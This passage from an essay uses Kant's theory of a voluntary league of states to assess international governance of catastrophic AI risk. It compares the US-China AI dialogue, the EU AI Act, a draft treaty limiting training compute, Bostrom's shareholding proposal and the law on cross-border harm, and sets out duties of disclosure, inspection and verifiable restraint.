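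In §61 of the Doctrine of Right, Kant called this league a permanent congress of states, which any neighbouring state could join. It would be voluntary, and its members could dissolve it at any time, unlike the American union, which has a constitution and so cannot be dissolved (6:351). States would settle their disputes there as people do in a lawsuit. His model was the assembly at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century, where the ministers of most European courts, and even of the smallest republics, brought complaints about attacks.

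Kant worried about size as well as the states' unwillingness. He thought that a state of nations spread over too large an area could not govern or protect its members (6:350), and that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows (8:367). In *Theory and Practice* he also feared that a single world commonwealth could become the worst kind of despotism (8:311).

Kant's worry that a world state would be too large to govern is weaker now that communication is faster, and a regulator that deals only with the largest data centres would have far fewer places to govern. Machines loyal to a ruler would make despotism a greater danger than it was in Kant's time. The worst design would be a world authority that forbade everyone else to build powerful AI and then built its own. A body that could inspect and forbid, but owned no powerful systems and drew its inspectors from many countries,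 would have fewer means of dominating anyone.

### Whether a congress can authorise anything

Some philosophers think that Kant should have insisted on a world state. Louis-Philippe Hodgson argues in *Realizing External Freedom* (2012) that Kant's reasons for forming a state also require a world state, because a person's freedom is incomplete while it depends on what foreign states decide. Otfried Höffe defends a federal world republic that would take over only the tasks that states cannot manage alone, which would presumably include preventing a worldwide AI catastrophe.

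*Kant's Concept of International Law* (Patrick Capps and Julian Rivers, 2010) argues that Kant wanted a loose confederation of republics without power to coerce its members, and that modern writers who find global government in his work have misread him. Kleingeld takes a middle position, in which such a league is a first step toward the goal of a federation with real powers, provided that states enter it by choice.

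The dispute matters because A could help a voluntary congress write a limit on training runs, then withdraw when it wanted to exceed the limit. Jürgen Habermas complained that Kant's league is meant to last but has no means of holding its members to their obligations. Capps and Rivers seem right about what Kant proposed for states, but Hodgson also seems right that the proposal falls short of what Kant's argument about authority requires.

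States can narrow the gap without founding a world state by making treaty withdrawal slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI treaty would need a notice period longer than a training run, with inspections continuing until the period ended. Such a treaty would be stricter than Kant's congress of states, which its members may dissolve whenever they like.

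A congress of this kind could not make a 1% risk of catastrophe conclusively rightful. Its permission would still count for much more than A's own opinion, because the people exposed would have taken part in giving it and no better authority would exist. We might call a risk it permitted provisionally rightful, as Kant called property outside a civil condition, though he never applied the idea to permission to endanger people.

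### How existing and proposed arrangements compare

The table scores seven arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. The last two are proposals that no government has adopted.

| Arrangement | Represents everyone exposed | Public rules that others can check | Judge who is not a party | Binds the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | No, two governments | No | No | No |
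| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Mostly, through governments | No, advice and discussion only | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Partly, through states that join | Partly, general duties with security exemptions | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No, under 6% of humanity | Yes, for the EU market | Yes, in disputes with companies | Partly, companies but not foreign governments |
| White House accord | No, one government and six companies | Partly | Partly, outside auditors | No, it is voluntary |
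| Draft treaty against premature superintelligence | No, the US and China lead | Yes, limits on training | No, the leading parties verify | Partly, others more than the two leaders |
| Worldwide shareholding in AI companies | Partly, in proportion to wealth | Partly, the host country's law | Partly, the host country's courts | No, the host government keeps control |

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S.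 AI Dialogue".

The governments have since added little that anyone else can check. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would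 monitor compliance. The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The incident channel could become more useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Even a perfect version would leave out people in other countries, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through it.

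The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, so it comes closer than anything else in the table to representing everyone at risk. But the panel only advises, the dialogue makes no rules, and neither has a mandate to cover military AI.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its drafters kept its principles general. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. State A could therefore join and still run the secret programme in Case 1.

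The EU AI Act has detailed rules, real fines and courts that companies can appeal to. Druzin and colleagues object that it does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. That objection now looks a little harsh, because the EU's 2025 code of practice for the most powerful models lists loss of control among the risks companies should assess. But the Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. Kenyans also have no vote on the Act, and it protects them only if a company makes its models safer everywhere to sell them in Europe.

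The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Audits could catch dangerous work early. But a company that signed voluntarily can stop complying, and a Kenyan has even less power over the accord than over the statute in Case 2.

Other governments have begun asking for something stronger. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester" charter, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The charter would cover human intervention when systems go wrong, reports of risks and incidents, independent evaluation of models, and beneficial use. It is meant to set internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk, which A may not set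 for everyone else. Kenya would be represented in the G20 only through the African Union.

The next day several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. On 4 December King Charles and several AI companies published ten principles, including a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. The main obstacle is probably the United States, which Trump has said opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

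### A treaty that two states would run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most exact rules of any arrangement in the table. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is severe, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. States would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

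Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. States could punish cheating with sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a project as a last resort. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose to build up to it in stages.

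An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power lies, and they want changes to require the approval of only a few parties so that the council can act quickly. They expect most other countries to join, and think the coalition could suppress development in those that did not. On Kant's account, two states cannot make law for the rest, so the agreement has the same defect as Case 3. But its purpose is better than that of A and B in that case, since it would stop the most dangerous work instead of continuing it within limits.

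Limits on the computing power used for training would need to be lowered quickly, because better algorithms would make a fixed limit less and less safe. But acting quickly does not require two states to decide everything. An assembly of all the parties could decide how much danger is acceptable, and a small technical council could lower the limits whenever necessary to keep the danger within that level. Other members could then challenge the council before judges controlled by neither the United States nor China.

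### Shares instead of votes

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a way to give people abroad a financial stake in artificial general intelligence. One or more companies would develop it, regulated by the host country's government, and investors all over the world could buy shares in them. Rivals such as China could buy large holdings, which might make them less keen to race.

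Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his plan, but he compares it with the alternative of a US government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. If all Americans shared equally in a national project and nobody else had a share, it would be about 0.96. By this measure his plan is less unequal than the national project, but still very unequal.

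Votes could be more concentrated than profits. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1% of the total and ordinary shares the rest, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

The Kantian objection would remain even if everyone on earth owned one share with one vote. Shareholders own a company, but the company has no authority to decide how much danger strangers must bear. The host government keeps that decision and can change the rules, and foreign shareholders cannot vote it out. The plan might still be worth adopting to spread benefits and reduce rivalry, which is most of what Bostrom claims for it. He also doubts that powerful states would agree to a more inclusive body, such as a UN project, and on present evidence he is right.

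### The law on harm that crosses borders

International law already limits what A may do to Kenya. In 1941, after fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms in the American state of Washington, a tribunal held that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. Lawyers call the principle the no-harm rule. It requires due diligence, so a state must take reasonable steps to prevent significant harm but need not guarantee that none will occur.

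The UN's International Law Commission spelled out what this involves in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities. The articles are not a treaty, but parts reflect existing law. They cover the physical consequences of an activity and expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm, so A could not dismiss its 1% as too unlikely to matter. A would have to authorise the work in advance, assess the danger, notify the states it might affect, and consult them about prevention. A's duties would begin before anyone was hurt, which goes further than Ripstein's view that exposure to risk alone wrongs nobody.

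But if the consultations fail, A may go ahead as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. It may also withhold information that is vital to its national security. In Case 1, A would cite this exception for nearly everything Kenya wanted to know.

Druzin and colleagues look for a firmer duty in human rights law. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventing serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law, and that states must therefore regulate AI to protect the right to life. Governments could not wait for superforecasters and AI specialists to agree on the probability of harm, since the duty would not depend on such agreement.

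This is an argument about what the law requires, and no court has adopted it for AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. The principle also sets no level of acceptable risk. The UN's Human Rights Committee holds that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad when its activities affect them in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That would help the woman in Nairobi, but the United States denies that its duties under the main treaty on civil rights extend beyond its territory, and China has never ratified that treaty.

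Kenya would also struggle to find a court that could hear its case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, and China has none. The General Assembly can still ask the court for an advisory opinion by majority vote, and no state can veto the request. Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, led the campaign for the court's 2025 opinion on climate change, which affirmed a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A similar opinion on AI would give Kenya a public statement of the law from judges whom A had not chosen, though it would not bind A.

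Existing law therefore supplies part of a public standard. It requires A to assess the danger, give notice and consult, and it does not treat harm abroad as A's business alone. But it does not specify how much risk is too much, and it leaves that decision mostly to A.

### Speed, vetoes and despots

Even if all this is right, Kant's remedy may be useless for AI, because he wanted gradual reform and a company can develop a new model in months. The history of arms control is a little more encouraging. American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, though their governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. They managed this partly by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree on how to inspect. A quick AI treaty would probably have to begin with what states can already verify.

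Slow diplomacy is also a poor excuse for a state that helps set the pace of AI development. If a treaty would take five years and the dangerous system two, A can slow its own work and ask B to do the same. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes monitoring harder, as chips spread and AI begins to speed up AI research. This is a reason not to wait for a perfect institution. But a rival that refused every limit could still finish first while the others negotiated.

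The objection about vetoes is easier to answer once an institution exists. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, if that majority includes most developing and most developed countries. The new limits bind even parties that voted against them. An AI treaty could work the same way, with its procedure confined to catastrophic dangers so that no state could use it to block a neighbour's power station.

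A state can refuse to join, and Kant did not allow other states to force it. They could, however, refuse to sell it chips, as parties to the Montreal Protocol restrict trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with outsiders. A state that turned down an offer to join as an equal could no longer complain that the others had excluded it, although it could still object to being endangered. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, hold vetoes, so an AI treaty that relied on the Council for enforcement would fail the fourth condition.

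The objection about despotic governments is the hardest to answer. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. If a dictator votes to accept a risk, it is hard to see how the people he rules have accepted it. Kant thought every state should become a republic, with representatives and a legislature separate from the executive. But an institution that admitted only republics would leave most of humanity without even a bad representative, and might exclude one of the two leading AI powers.

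Section 55 of the Doctrine of Right suggests a partial answer, though Kant did not apply it to votes between states. If a government may send its people into danger only with their assent, a dictator has no authority to accept more danger for them, though he can still insist on less. An institution could therefore count his votes for stricter limits but seek other support before permitting a risk, for example from a citizens' assembly chosen by lot from all countries. It would also help to give individuals a direct right to complain, like the one at the European Court of Human Rights. Dictators might refuse to let their citizens join the assembly or file complaints. They could also vote for strict limits only to hold back a rival, and people would die if those limits delayed better medicine. These institutions would still represent the people exposed to the risk better than A's officials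 do.

### What a state owes in the meantime

State A cannot create a common authority alone, but its provisional right to keep what it has depends on working towards one. It can begin to meet the four conditions before a treaty requires it to.

**Disclosure.** A should publish the aim of its programme, its estimate of the danger and the evidence for it, but not its designs. If A's experts disagreed about the danger, it should publish the disagreement, not only the lower figure.

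Foreign governments need warning before an unusually dangerous training run, while they can still respond, and immediately after an incident that affects them. After Chernobyl, states took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. It requires notice to any country that the radiation may reach, so it is a better model than a private line between Washington and Beijing. A government could name an office to receive such warnings and set a deadline for sending them, to avoid a repeat of OpenAI's late email to a public inbox.

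**Inspection.** Outsiders need to be able to check whether what A publishes is true. According to Al Bayan, British officials have offered other countries the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute for independent evaluations. This could help governments that have no specialists of their own. But evaluating a finished model does not show what else a laboratory is training. To find that out, inspectors would need access to data centres, and some inspectors should come from countries that are neither A's allies nor its main rivals.

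**Restraint that others can verify.** While its offer of reciprocal limits remains open, A should hold off on training runs that its own experts think could cause a catastrophe. Other states can check whether A is holding back on the largest runs by tracking chip sales, monitoring power consumption, making surprise inspections and hearing from whistleblowers, as Scher and colleagues propose. Some cheating would still go undetected, so a state that wants others to trust it should choose limits that are easy to observe, even if subtler ones would burden it less.

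In Case 1, A would have to end the secrecy before it could meet any of these duties. In Case 2, A's legislature could write them into the licences and give foreign governments the right to complain to the regulator. In Case 3, A and B could send their inspection reports to every other government and admit inspectors from countries without laboratories. They would lose little secrecy, since each already lets its main rival inspect its laboratories.
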